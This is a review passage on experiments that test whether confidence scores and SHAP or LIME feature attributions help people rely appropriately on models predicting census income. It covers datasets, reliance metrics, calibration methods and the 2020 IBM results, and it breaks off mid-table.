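# Feature attributions and confidence scores as aids to reliance in census income prediction experiments

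## The census income task and how reliance on a model is measured

Census income prediction experiments study how people use advice from a machine-learning model. A participant reads a short profile of an unnamed person from a US government survey and guesses whether that person earns more than a set amount a year. A model trained on thousands of similar records also makes a prediction, which the participant can accept or reject. Researchers vary the information shown next to that prediction. Some participants see a confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to the class it predicts. Others see a feature attribution, a list or bar chart of how much each item in the profile pushed the prediction up or down. Some see both, and a comparison group sees only the prediction. The experiments test whether either display helps people follow the model when it is right and overrule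 it when it is wrong.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an experiment at IBM Research in which the task is to predict from eight attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A typical profile is of a married white man of 50 with 10 years of education, who works 40 hours a week for a private employer in an executive or managerial job.

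The man's job suggests that he earns above the line, but his schooling suggests that he doesn't. The participants were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through the website Amazon Mechanical Turk, and they had no special knowledge of incomes. So the researchers printed a hint beside each attribute, giving the number of people in 10 with that attribute who earn above the line. The hint is 5 for executives and managers and 2 for people with this man's schooling. None of the eight hints is higher than 5, and participants still had to weigh them together.

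### The records and the reasons for using them

The profile comes from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* data set, which Barry Becker extracted from 1994 census data. It describes 48,842 people by 14 attributes each and labels each person's income as above or below $50,000. Experimenters usually keep only the eight or so attributes that matter most to a model, so that participants have less to read.

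Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the file to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households, and recovered the exact incomes behind the labels. Median income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile (the 89th among women). Answering "below" for everyone in the file would therefore be right about three times in four, compared with 84% for a model. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), an experiment on the same data, still mistakenly describes $50,000 as roughly the middle income of the time.

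As a replacement, Ding and colleagues prepared files from the American Community Survey, a legally mandatory survey sent to about 3.5 million households a year. Their national income file for 2018 covers 1,664,500 people and keeps the $50,000 threshold. Because pay had risen since 1994, always giving the more common answer is right only 63.1% of the time on this file, and a standard model reaches 79.7%. Some of the newer reliance experiments use these records. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) sampled records from across the country, while *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) used only those of Californians.

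Chen and colleagues chose income prediction because they wanted a task that the general population could reason about, that took no more than a couple of minutes per case, and that people could not do very accurately without help. Behzad and colleagues add that people estimate each other's incomes in everyday life. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, argue that participants who know nothing about a subject can only follow the model blindly, which is different from being unsure. Guessing incomes takes mostly common sense, and some profiles are easy while others are hard, so the same person will be confident on one trial and doubtful on the next.

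The survey also supplies the true answer. Researchers can mark every response, tell participants how they did and pay them for being right.

The model also makes mistakes, so people sometimes have reason to overrule it. Zhang and colleagues' model was right on 84% of records it had not seen before, Papantonis and Belle's on 82%, Chen and colleagues' on 80.8% and Behzad and colleagues' on 80%. That range is normal for this task, but higher accuracy is possible. Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, kept eleven attributes, including capital gains and losses, and their model reached about 88%.

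People come fairly close to these figures unaided. Zhang and colleagues contrast their task with Lai and Tan's 2019 task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where the model scored 87% and people scored 51%. With a gap that wide, anything that makes people follow the model more will raise their accuracy, whether or not they have learned to tell its good predictions from its bad ones. On the income profiles in the IBM experiment, the gap was about ten points, with the model at 75% and people at 65%.

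The 75% there is lower than the model's usual 84% because the researchers did not pick profiles at random. They divided the range of confidence scores for a two-way prediction, 50% to 100%, into five bands and drew eight profiles from each, so participants saw a far larger share of doubtful cases than the population contains. Chen and colleagues chose ten correct predictions and six wrong ones, so the model was right only 62.5% of the time. Khadar and colleagues showed eight borderline cases, of which the model got four wrong. Selecting cases this way gives researchers enough errors to study, but it also means that "accuracy with the model's help" describes only the chosen profiles and would be different for a random sample of people.

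### Moving the threshold

A $50,000 salary was good in 1994 but is much more ordinary now, so present-day participants who take the question at face value will misjudge it. Several teams have raised the threshold to account for inflation. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, applied the 76.45% rise in US prices between 1994 and January 2020, when they ran their experiment, and asked about $88,000. Papantonis and Belle calculated a rise of 101.09% and rounded the result to $100,000. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, report the newest experiment on the 1994 records, which adjusts every dollar amount in the file.

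Adjusting the income threshold for inflation changes the wording of the question but not the correct answers. Anyone who earned more than $50,000 in 1994 now counts as earning more than $88,000 or $100,000. The adjustment does not account for how the job market has changed since 1994. The 2025 journal version of *Why not both?* describes a partial remedy, which was to pick only profiles whose link between attributes and income still holds today.

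Behzad and colleagues set the line at $80,000 for records from 2018 and do not explain the figure. Moving the line changes how many people fall on each side, and so how hard the guess is. When Ding and colleagues moved it from $6,000 to $70,000 on the 1994 data, their model's accuracy varied substantially. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) instead asked whether each person earned more than the median. Because experiments use so many versions of the task, comparing their raw accuracy figures is not very informative. It is safer to compare differences between groups within one experiment.

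### What happens in a trial

In the IBM experiment, participants practiced on 20 profiles, learning the right answer after each, and then judged 40 more in the main task. For each of these, the participant studied the profile, gave an answer, and then saw the model's prediction with any extra display assigned to their group. They chose between the two answers, unless the answers matched, in which case the computer recorded the shared answer as final. Afterward, the participant learned who had been right. Participants received $3 for taking part, gained five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one. A ten-second delay before each submission discouraged them from clicking through. Papantonis and Belle used the same sequence and also had participants rate their own confidence when they gave their first answer.

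Alufaisan, Behzad, Marusich and their colleagues used a shorter trial. Participants saw the profile and the prediction, with any explanation, together or one right after the other, and answered once.

Chen and colleagues describe the trade-offs between the versions. Asking for a first answer shows whether the person initially disagreed with the model and how well people do alone. But few real decision aids work that way, and people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. The one-answer trial is more natural but doesn't record what the person would have said without the model. As a compromise, Chen and colleagues had participants judge all 16 profiles alone and then judge the same 16 in a new order with the model's help. Participants often failed to notice the repeats. Khadar and colleagues did much the same with their eight profiles.

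### Measuring reliance

Reliance means acting on the model's prediction, as seen in a person's final answers. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong. In these experiments, trust calibration means relying more on predictions that are more likely to be right. The word "trust" is a little misleading, since the term describes what people do, not how they feel about the model.

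These experiments measure reliance mainly with two percentages. The switch percentage is the share of disagreements in which a person drops their own answer for the model's. The agreement percentage is the share of all trials in which the person's final answer matches the model's, including those where the two agreed from the start.

Suppose a participant judges 40 profiles, at first disagrees with the model on 12 of them, and then switches to the model's prediction on 5 of those 12. The switch percentage is 5 out of 12, or 42%. The agreement percentage counts those 5 switches plus the 28 trials where the participant and the model agreed all along, which makes 33 out of 40, or 82.5%.

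The second figure overstates reliance, because most of the agreement has nothing to do with the model. If this participant had ignored every prediction, the agreement percentage would still have been 70%, because 28 of the first answers happened to match. Papantonis and Belle object that agreement may be pure coincidence, and Zhang and colleagues treat switching as the stricter measure for a similar reason. Experiments that collect only one answer per trial can't measure switching, because there is no first answer to switch from. They can report only some form of agreement, which Behzad and colleagues call compliance, and it should be interpreted by comparing one group with another.

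Neither number shows calibration until it is broken down. Say that the model's confidence was high in six of the twelve disagreements and low in the other six:

| Model's confidence | Disagreements | Switches | Switch percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Low | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| All | 12 | 5 | 42% |

This participant switches mostly when the model's confidence is high, which is a sign of trust calibration. Another participant might switch three times in the high row and twice in the low one, giving the same overall figure of 42% with hardly any calibration. One person's results are also weak evidence, because a single switch changes the rate in either row by 17 percentage points. In practice, the high row often has fewer cases, since people and models tend to agree on the easy ones. Researchers therefore average over many participants.

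Even a table like this one shows only whether reliance follows the score, not whether the model was right. With two possible answers, exactly one party to any disagreement is correct, so every switch either corrects a mistake or creates one. Suppose the model was wrong in three of the five switches. The participant then corrected two answers and made three wrong, ending with one fewer correct answer than without the model, although the split between 67% and 17% still looks like good calibration. If the scores are accurate, this will not happen often over many cases, because high-scored predictions are right more often. It can easily happen over forty profiles, and it will keep happening if the scores are inaccurate.

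The solution is to also sort the trials by whether the model's prediction was correct. Behzad and colleagues chose their profiles with this in mind. The model got eight of the 40 profiles in the main task wrong, four with a suitably low confidence score and four with a misleadingly high one, and the researchers counted compliance separately for each kind. Marusich and colleagues also report reliance separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

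### Whether the task is too artificial

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that a method's success in experiments like these does not generalize to real decisions. They count predicting a person's income among the "highly simplified or unrealistic tasks" common in this literature, and they object to using crowdworkers in place of experts. They say a fair test needs the real task, real data, the professionals who do the work, and a design that isolates the effect of the explanation.

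They support this with an experiment on online shopping fraud. In 2021 Jesus and colleagues had found that explanations made three professional fraud analysts more accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15% of the transactions, as in the live system, compared with 50% in the earlier study. The new study also weighted errors by how much money they cost and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. Under these conditions, the explanations no longer helped the analysts.

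That reversal is a serious warning for census experiments, which also rebalance their cases and count all errors alike. It is weaker evidence about crowdworkers, because the same analysts took part both times, so expertise can't explain the reversal, and the experiment never compared professionals with lay people.

One argument for simple tasks is that they cost less. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a scheme in which studies with real people and simplified tasks form a middle level, between automatic checks on an explanation and trials in the workplace. Alufaisan and colleagues place their experiment at this middle level. They paid 300 people $4 each, $1,200 in all, for a session of about 18 minutes, and could randomly assign 50 people to each version of the display. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts and could not randomize them, so they randomized transactions instead.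 Every analyst saw the plain data first, then the model's score, then the explanations, so practice may account for some of the differences between displays.

The other part of the defence is that some of the behaviour these experiments test probably depends little on the subject, such as whether people rely more on a prediction marked 90% than on one marked 60%. But people's ability to spot a model's mistake from a chart of attributes depends a great deal on what they know about the subject, so a result from crowdworkers guessing incomes is a weaker guide to how well a fraud analyst or a doctor would do this. The more recent census experiments by Behzad and Marusich and their colleagues also used lay participants recruited online, so the same doubt applies to them.

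## What a confidence score and a feature attribution each tell the reader

A confidence score and a feature attribution come from the same model output. For each profile, an income model estimates the probability that the person earns above the threshold. It predicts "above" if that probability is over 50% and "below" otherwise, so a 30% chance of "above" becomes a prediction of "below" with a confidence score of 70%. A feature attribution divides the same output among the items in the profile.

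### How a model arrives at a confidence score

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. The total is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of "above" divided by the chance of "below". A standard formula turns it into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, +1 to 73%, +2 to 88% and −1 to 27%. Gradient boosting also produces log-odds, but it gets them by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A random forest grows its trees separately and lets them vote. If 70 trees out of 100 vote "above", the score is 70%. (Some software averages the trees' probabilities instead of counting votes.)

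All of these numbers look like probabilities, but a reader can treat them as probabilities only if they match how often the model is right. A score is calibrated if, for example, the model is right in about 80% of the cases scored near 80%. The IBM experiment depended on calibration because it presented the score as a frequency. Participants read that the model's prediction was "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one", because Zhang and colleagues expected people to understand frequencies better than probabilities. N was the confidence score multiplied by 10 and rounded, so a score of 92% appeared as 9 times out of 10. Rounding causes a small problem for scores above 95%, which become 10 out of 10 and seem to guarantee that the prediction is correct.

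The phrase "individuals similar to this one" is also imprecise, because calibration concerns everyone with roughly the same score, and those people may have little else in common. A model can be right about 80% of the profiles it scores at 80% and still do much worse on a group within them, such as the self-employed.

A calibrated score can still be uninformative. About three-quarters of the people in the 1994 file earned below the income threshold, so a model could output "below, 76%" for everyone and be almost perfectly calibrated. Because the score would never change, it would be useless for deciding which predictions to follow.

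### Checking and repairing the score

To check calibration, researchers run the model on records not used to train it and sort the profiles into bins by predicted probability. In each bin, they compare the average prediction with the share of people who earned above the threshold. According to *Probability calibration*, in the user guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, a plot of these pairs is the usual test. A single summary figure such as the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, can mislead. The Brier score also improves when a model gets better at telling high earners from low earners, so the model with the better score may be the worse calibrated of two.

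Zhang and colleagues checked their models and found that the predicted probabilities matched the outcomes very well. As a rough cross-check, they spread the profiles evenly over the confidence range, so the average confidence should be around 75%, which is also the share of profiles the model got right. Behzad and colleagues chose profiles by whether the model got them right, which breaks the match between confidence and accuracy for the cases participants see, even if the scores are calibrated for the population.

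Random forests often fail the check. For example, a teenager who works ten hours a week has practically no chance of earning above the line, but the forest can give a 0% chance of "above" only if every tree votes "below". Each tree works with a random selection of the attributes, so a few trees will probably get the case wrong, and their errors can only raise the share of "above" votes. If eight trees in 100 vote "above", the forest's confidence is 92% when it should be almost 100%. The same thing happens at the other end of the scale. In a scikit-learn demonstration, a random forest's probabilities peak at about 0.2 and 0.9 and rarely come close to 0 or 1.

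Naive Bayes, by contrast, tends to produce confidence scores that are too high, because it treats each attribute as separate evidence. Education and occupation overlap, for example, but the model counts both in full.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) trained a random forest on five attributes from the *Adult* census data and showed its confidence score to students. They warned that raw scores are often poorly calibrated and could mislead users.

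There are two standard repairs, and Zhang and colleagues name both as remedies for models whose scores don't match the outcomes. Platt scaling passes the model's raw output, f, through a curve with two adjustable numbers:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(A × f + B))

The software fits A and B to make the known outcomes as probable as possible. If f is the log-odds of a forest's vote share, then A = −1 and B = 0 leave every score unchanged. Changing A to −1.5 while B stays at 0 raises an underconfident score of 80% to 89% and leaves a score of 50% unchanged.

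Isotonic regression instead fits a step function, in which the corrected score can rise or stay level but never fall as the raw score rises. It chooses the steps that best fit the outcomes. This can correct any distortion that leaves the cases in the right order, whereas Platt scaling assumes the distortion is S-shaped. But if there are few records, isotonic regression will fit chance patterns in them. According to scikit-learn's documentation, it does at least as well as Platt scaling from about 1,000 records.

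Either repair should use records the model did not train on. A model does better on its own training data than on new cases, so a correction fitted to that data would push the scores too close to 0 and 1. Neither repair can fix a bad ranking. If a model gives higher probabilities to the wrong people, Platt scaling keeps them in the same order, and isotonic regression can at most turn some differences into ties.

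### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The attributions in the IBM experiment came from SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted from game theory. In 1953 Shapley had proposed a way to share out a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are the attributes and the payoff is the model's output:

output = base value + sum of the contributions

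The base value is the model's average output, which is the best available guess about a person whose attributes are all unknown. SHAP then fills in the attributes one at a time and measures how far each one moves the expected output, averaging over the possible values of those not yet filled in.

The order in which features are revealed usually affects how much each one contributes. In an invented example, a model uses only marital status and occupation, and its base value is −1.2 in log-odds. For a married manager, revealing marital status first raises the output to −0.4, and revealing occupation then raises it to +0.8, so marital status contributes +0.8 and occupation +1.2. In the opposite order, occupation raises the output to −0.6 and marital status then raises it to +0.8, so occupation contributes +0.6 and marital status +1.4. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives +1.1 for marital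 status and +0.9 for occupation. Adding both to the base value gives +0.8, the model's actual output.

With M attributes, the contribution of one of them is a weighted average over every set S of the others:

contribution = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × (expected output with S and the attribute known − expected output with only S known)

Here |S| is the number of attributes in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the attributes in S come before the attribute being scored. Eight attributes have 40,320 orders but only 256 sets, and tree-based models have a faster exact method.

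Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of dividing the output among the attributes that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing attribute must get zero, and an attribute's contribution must not fall when the model changes to depend on it more. The theorem does not specify what hiding an attribute means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the options. If a 22-year-old's occupation is hidden, the software can average over everyone's occupations, including senior executives', or only over those of people in their early twenties. The two methods give the same contributions only when the attributes are independent, which they are not in census data.

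The starting point can vary too, even between two examples in the SHAP software's documentation that use the same census records. In *Census income classification with XGBoost*, the program derives the reference population from the trees, while the code in *Census income classification with scikit-learn* compares each person with a made-up individual who has the median value of every attribute. A contribution of +1.1 is therefore relative to a starting point that the display rarely identifies.

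The units also affect how to read an attribution. For XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, SHAP's *waterfall plot* page explains that the default unit is log-odds. Log-odds suit addition because they have no upper or lower limit, but the same contribution can change the probability by very different amounts. A bar of +1.1 raises a 23% chance to 48%, but it raises an 80% chance to 92%, a gain about half as large.

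Most displays draw the contributions as horizontal bars, with longer bars for larger effects. In the IBM version, orange bars showed contributions toward "above", blue bars showed contributions toward "below", and a light blue bar at the bottom showed the base value. Zhang and colleagues described this light blue bar to participants as the chance for a person with average values in every attribute. Strictly, that chance equals the model's average output only if the model is linear.

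Chen and colleagues note that feature attributions help people understand how a model uses attributes to reach a prediction, but not how the prediction ought to be made. A long bar for marital status doesn't show that marriage raises people's pay, or that the model is right to give it so much weight.

### LIME and anchors

LIME, the other common method, approximates the model near one case. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) describe the procedure in *Show or Suppress?*. The software generates many profiles close to the real one, perhaps with a slightly different age or another occupation, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to closer profiles and penalizing large coefficients. In their version, each bar shows an attribute's coefficient multiplied by the attribute's value.

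These bars add up to the output of the linear model, which can differ from the original model's output because the line is fitted to the whole neighbourhood and the real profile is only one point in it. The original model might put a person's chance of earning above the threshold at 52% while LIME's line gives 60% for the same person. Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular choice of weights, with no penalty, makes the line pass through the original model's output and gives exactly the SHAP values. LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb and don't do this, so adding up its bars to judge how sure the model is gives an approximation, and sometimes a poor one.

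The two methods can also rank attributes differently. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks in 2022. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreement is unavoidable because each method builds in its own assumptions about what importance means.

An anchor is an if-then rule, such as "if the person is unmarried and under 25, the model predicts income below the threshold", that holds for nearly every profile meeting its conditions. It doesn't give an amount for each attribute, so readers can't add up the attributes' contributions.

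### Two profiles with the same top bar

The following example uses invented numbers in log-odds. The model predicts "above" for both people.

| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Marital status | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Occupation | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Years of education | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Age | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Hours per week | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Sum | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| Confidence score | 92% | 52.5% |
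| In the IBM wording | correct 9 times out of 10 | correct 5 times out of 10 |

The model's confidence is close to 100% for the first person and close to 50% for the second. Yet the longest attribute bar is the same in both charts. It is for being married, which looks like a sensible reason for the prediction. A reader has to add up all the bars in the second chart to see that the model's confidence is low.

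The sum must include the base value, which is easy to overlook because it isn't a fact about the person. Without it, the second profile comes to +1.3, or 79%, and a roughly even chance looks like a fairly safe prediction. The XGBoost example in SHAP's own documentation colours each person by the sum of their contributions without adding the base value, yet labels the scale as the log-odds of earning over $50,000.

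A reader who gets the sum right still has to convert it into a probability, and few people without training in statistics would know that +2.5 means 92%. The confidence score gives the probability directly.

### Whether an uncertain prediction looks uncertain

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues suggested how readers might notice a model's uncertainty without doing the arithmetic, but their own experiment did not support the idea. They thought that when a model is unsure, perhaps no attribute makes a strong contribution, so the chart would look inconclusive and put the reader on guard. An attribution would then work as a rough confidence score that also gave reasons.

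When the attributions sum to nearly zero, the contributions toward "above" and "below" nearly balance. This can happen because all the bars are short or because long bars cancel out, and either pattern might make the prediction look uncertain to the reader.

Most people in the census file earn below the threshold, so the model's base value is well on the "below" side, at −1.2 in the example. For an uncertain prediction, where the output is near zero, the attributes must together contribute about +1.2, so at least some bars have to point toward "above". If every bar is close to zero, the output stays near −1.2 and the model predicts "below" with about 77% confidence. On this task, then, the flattest charts go with fairly confident predictions, and the charts for uncertain predictions usually have some bars that visibly point toward "above". Those bars often show the same attribute, since Zhang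 and colleagues observed that marital status frequently appears as the main reason whatever the model's confidence.

Weerts and colleagues had proposed another way for a chart to raise doubts. Readers may question the prediction if a large contribution contradicts what they know, or accept it if the contribution points to something they missed. They don't have to add anything up, but they need to know the subject well enough to recognise a bad reason. The method fails when the model is wrong for reasons that look good.

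### What an ideal reader would learn

A more general objection comes from decision theory. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, ask how much an explanation could improve the decisions of an ideal agent. This agent knows how often each income class occurs with each combination of attributes, updates its beliefs correctly and always picks the answer with the highest expected payoff. Write R for the average payoff it achieves with some set of information. Their first proposition is that

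R(attributes, prediction, explanation) = R(attributes, prediction)

The explanation has no value to this agent. The proof relies on the software computing the explanation from the attributes and the prediction. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain profile earn above the threshold. Everyone with that profile gets the same chart, whatever they earn, so seeing it leaves the agent's estimate at 60%.

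Guo and colleagues add that an ideal agent gains nothing from the prediction itself if it already has every attribute the model used. The same reasoning applies to a confidence score, which is also calculated from those attributes. The proposition therefore can't explain why one display might work better than the other, but it does rule out the idea that a chart helps by supplying evidence about the person that the profile lacks.

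A complete SHAP chart with numbers and a base value contains more information than the confidence score, because a reader can work out the score by adding up the chart's values and converting the total, but can't work out the chart from the score. An agent that saw only the display, without the profile, could therefore always do at least as well with the chart as with the score. If real people rely on the model more sensibly when they see the score, the reason must be what they manage to do with the chart, since the chart isn't missing any information that the score provides.

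Guo and colleagues use the ideal agent as a benchmark and describe several ways real readers may fall short of it. Some readers take in the profile imprecisely, and a chart may make the relevant parts easier to use. Others understand the case but choose badly because they lack time or attention. Checking whether the chart's bars agree with their own view of what matters may help them judge the prediction better. A reader who knows neither how attributes relate to income nor how often the model is right can't judge either the prediction or the chart. To help this reader, the display would have to give the chance that the prediction is correct, as a calibrated confidence score does. Zhang and colleagues printed hints beside each attribute, so their participants were not quite this uninformed.

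The ambivalent-bars hypothesis could still be true, because it concerns readers who can't work out the model's uncertainty themselves. Explanations can raise real people's accuracy. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, they found that highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points over showing only the prediction. But highlighting random words raised it by about 7, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may have had little to do with which words were highlighted.

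*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant of the SHAP chart that shows how each attribute affects the value of the information people had failed to use in their own decisions. An ideal agent would gain nothing from this chart either, but in a crowdsourced experiment, people who saw it alongside ordinary SHAP improved more over their unaided decisions than people who saw ordinary SHAP alone.

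## How showing confidence changed reliance in the 2020 IBM experiment

The 2020 IBM paper by Zhang and colleagues reported two experiments. Experiment 1 tested the confidence score alone, and Experiment 2 added SHAP charts. In Experiment 1, participants who saw the score switched to the model's answer more often, mostly when the model's confidence was very high, but their final answers were no more accurate. The score changed their choices even though an ideal agent could have worked out the same information from the profile.

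### Eight groups of nine

The researchers recruited 72 workers through Mechanical Turk and assigned nine to each of eight groups, which covered every combination of three conditions. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence score. Half saw its prediction, while the others had to decide whether to use a prediction they couldn't see. Half worked with a model that used all eight attributes, and the rest with a model that lacked marital status.

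Each group had only nine people, but the researchers could measure the effect of the score by comparing all 36 people who saw it with all 36 who didn't, because both halves contained the same mix of the other conditions. The small groups matter more for finer questions, such as whether the score works differently for people who can't see the prediction, because that comparison has only 18 people in each combination of score and prediction.

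All participants otherwise did the same task. They completed 20 practice trials and then 40 main trials, eight from each confidence band. They saw hints beside the attributes and got feedback after every answer.

Participants gained five cents for each correct answer and lost two cents for each wrong one, which gave them a weak reason to choose carefully. Someone who ignored the model and got 65% right, the average for people alone, would earn $1.02 over the 40 main trials. Someone who always used the model's answer would earn $1.30. Both also received the $3 for taking part, and how well they used the model changed their total pay by at most a few dozen cents.

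### More switching above 80% confidence

Zhang and colleagues found that participants who saw the confidence score had a higher switch percentage than those who didn't, F(1,64) = 4.64, p = .035. The F statistic compares the difference between groups with the variation among people in the same group, and 64 is the number of participants minus the number of groups. The p-value means that if the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time.

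This is fairly weak evidence. An F of 4.64 with 36 people on each side of the comparison corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much people in the same group vary. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.98 standard deviations, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

There is much stronger evidence that the score changed which predictions people accepted. The effect of showing it depended on how confident the model was, an interaction with F(4,256) = 15.8 and p below .001. A common measure of effect size, partial eta squared, can be worked out from these figures:

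partial eta squared = (F × first number in brackets) / (F × first number + second number)

The effect size is 0.20 for the interaction and 0.07 for the overall rise in switching. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the overall rise compares different people while the interaction compares confidence bands within the same person's answers. Still, an interaction this strong is unlikely to be due to chance.

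Participants who saw confidence scores switched to the model's prediction more often when its confidence was higher, and the increase over the groups without scores occurred at confidence levels above 80%. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that showing scores led people to accept more high-confidence predictions, but not that it made them more cautious about low-confidence ones.

Without scores, how often participants switched to the model's prediction did not vary significantly with its confidence. They treated high-confidence predictions much like those little better than chance, even though they could see all the attributes. One likely reason is that participants who disagreed with the model had already studied the profile and reached the opposite answer, so the attributes that led to its high confidence had already failed to convince them.

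A simple calculation suggests that people should switch to the model's prediction even at some confidence levels below 80%. Suppose a participant is right on 65% of profiles in every confidence band and makes mistakes independently of the model's. At 75% confidence, the model is right and the participant wrong on 0.75 × 0.35 = 26% of profiles, while the participant is right and the model wrong on 0.25 × 0.65 = 16%. The model would then be right in about 62% of their disagreements. Under these assumptions, switching improves accuracy whenever the model's confidence is above 65%, the participant's own accuracy. In reality, profiles that are hard for the model are often hard for people too, so the break-even point would vary from case to case.

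The agreement percentage showed the same pattern more weakly, with an interaction of F(4,256) = 3.82, p = .005. A weaker result is expected because the trials without a disagreement dilute any change in switching. For example, someone might disagree with the model on two of the eight profiles in the top band. If seeing the score leads them to switch on one of them, their switch percentage for the band rises by 50 points, but their agreement percentage rises by only 12.5 points.

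### Using a prediction without seeing it

Half of the participants had to choose between their own answer and the model's without knowing the model's answer. This is a stricter test of whether people rely on the model because of its confidence.

When participants can see the model's prediction, they may switch to it for reasons that have little to do with the model's reliability. A participant who answered "below" and then sees "above" might look at the profile again, notice the executive job and decide that "above" makes more sense. The researchers would count this as a switch, although the participant may only have needed a second look at the profile. Hiding the prediction rules this out. Participants may still choose the model because the profile is confusing, but they can do that with or without the confidence score. If those who see the score choose the model more often when its confidence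 is high, the score is the likely reason.

The wording of the display made this test possible, because "Correct 9 times out of 10" gives the chance that the model is right without revealing whether it predicts "above" or "below". Showing a 90% chance of earning above the line would have revealed the prediction.

Zhang and colleagues found that the confidence score still affected reliance when the model's predictions were hidden. Participants were willing to give up their own answer for one they couldn't see if the score was high enough, so the score does more than make a visible answer look convincing.

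More recently, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) treated these as separate kinds of decision in *AI, Take the Wheel*. They call it delegation when people let an AI system act without seeing its output, and adoption when people see a suggestion and decide whether to use it. They studied both in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering certain questions on its own. On other questions, they could accept or reject its visible suggestions.

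The agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it, and eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active. So people can delegate quite sensibly based on a track record. The IBM participants also learned something about the model's record from the feedback, but with the score they could decide case by case. Gor and colleagues note that researchers rarely study delegation and adoption in the same people. The IBM experiment didn't study both in the same people either, since each participant saw the predictions throughout or not at all, so we can't learn from it whether a person who accepts a visible prediction at 85% confidence would also accept it unseen.

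### An attribute the model lacked

People who use a model at work often have information that the model lacks. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues gave half of the participants a model that did not use marital status, which those participants could still see in the profile. If people account for what a model is missing, they should rely on this version less, at least when marital status matters to the case. Reliance did not differ significantly between the two versions.

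This result is weak evidence for two reasons. First, with 36 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Second, the attribute missing from the model gave participants little advantage. Marital status is often the most influential attribute when a model has it, yet the models' accuracy on randomly chosen records stayed between 83% and 84%. The model could presumably recover much of the same information from attributes such as age, sex and working hours.

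Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) withheld more useful information from the model in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. Their 664 participants estimated house prices with help from a model that lacked three of the eight features participants saw, including the number of bathrooms and a rating of the house's materials. Without those three features, the model's accuracy fell from 81% to 70%.

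Some participants saw a reminder of the missing features beside every house. The reminders changed how they combined the model's estimate with the missing features, especially among people with more experience browsing for homes, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Participants in every group, including those without reminders, learned to use the two most informative missing features, and their estimates were on average about $17,800 closer to the sale price than the model's. People evidently can use information a model lacks when it matters enough, and the IBM experiment may have withheld too little from the model to show this.

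### More reliance and better-matched reliance

Later papers often shorten the IBM result to a statement about trust. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, accurately write that showing the model's confidence helps to calibrate trust but is not enough to improve joint decisions. People relied on the model more overall, and they also matched their reliance better to its confidence. The looser summary that confidence scores "improve trust" merges these two effects.

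Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show how to separate them. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the model's answer when the two disagree, which is what the switch percentage measures. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker and divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from switching too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong cases.

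In this invented example, each person disagrees with the model 20 times. The model's confidence is high in ten of these disagreements, and it is right in eight of them. Its confidence is low in the other ten, and it is right in four. Where a person switches on only some of the cases in a column, the last column assumes they pick those cases at random.

| Person | Switches when the model is confident | Switches when the model is doubtful | Switch percentage | Expected correct answers |
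|---|---|---|---|---|
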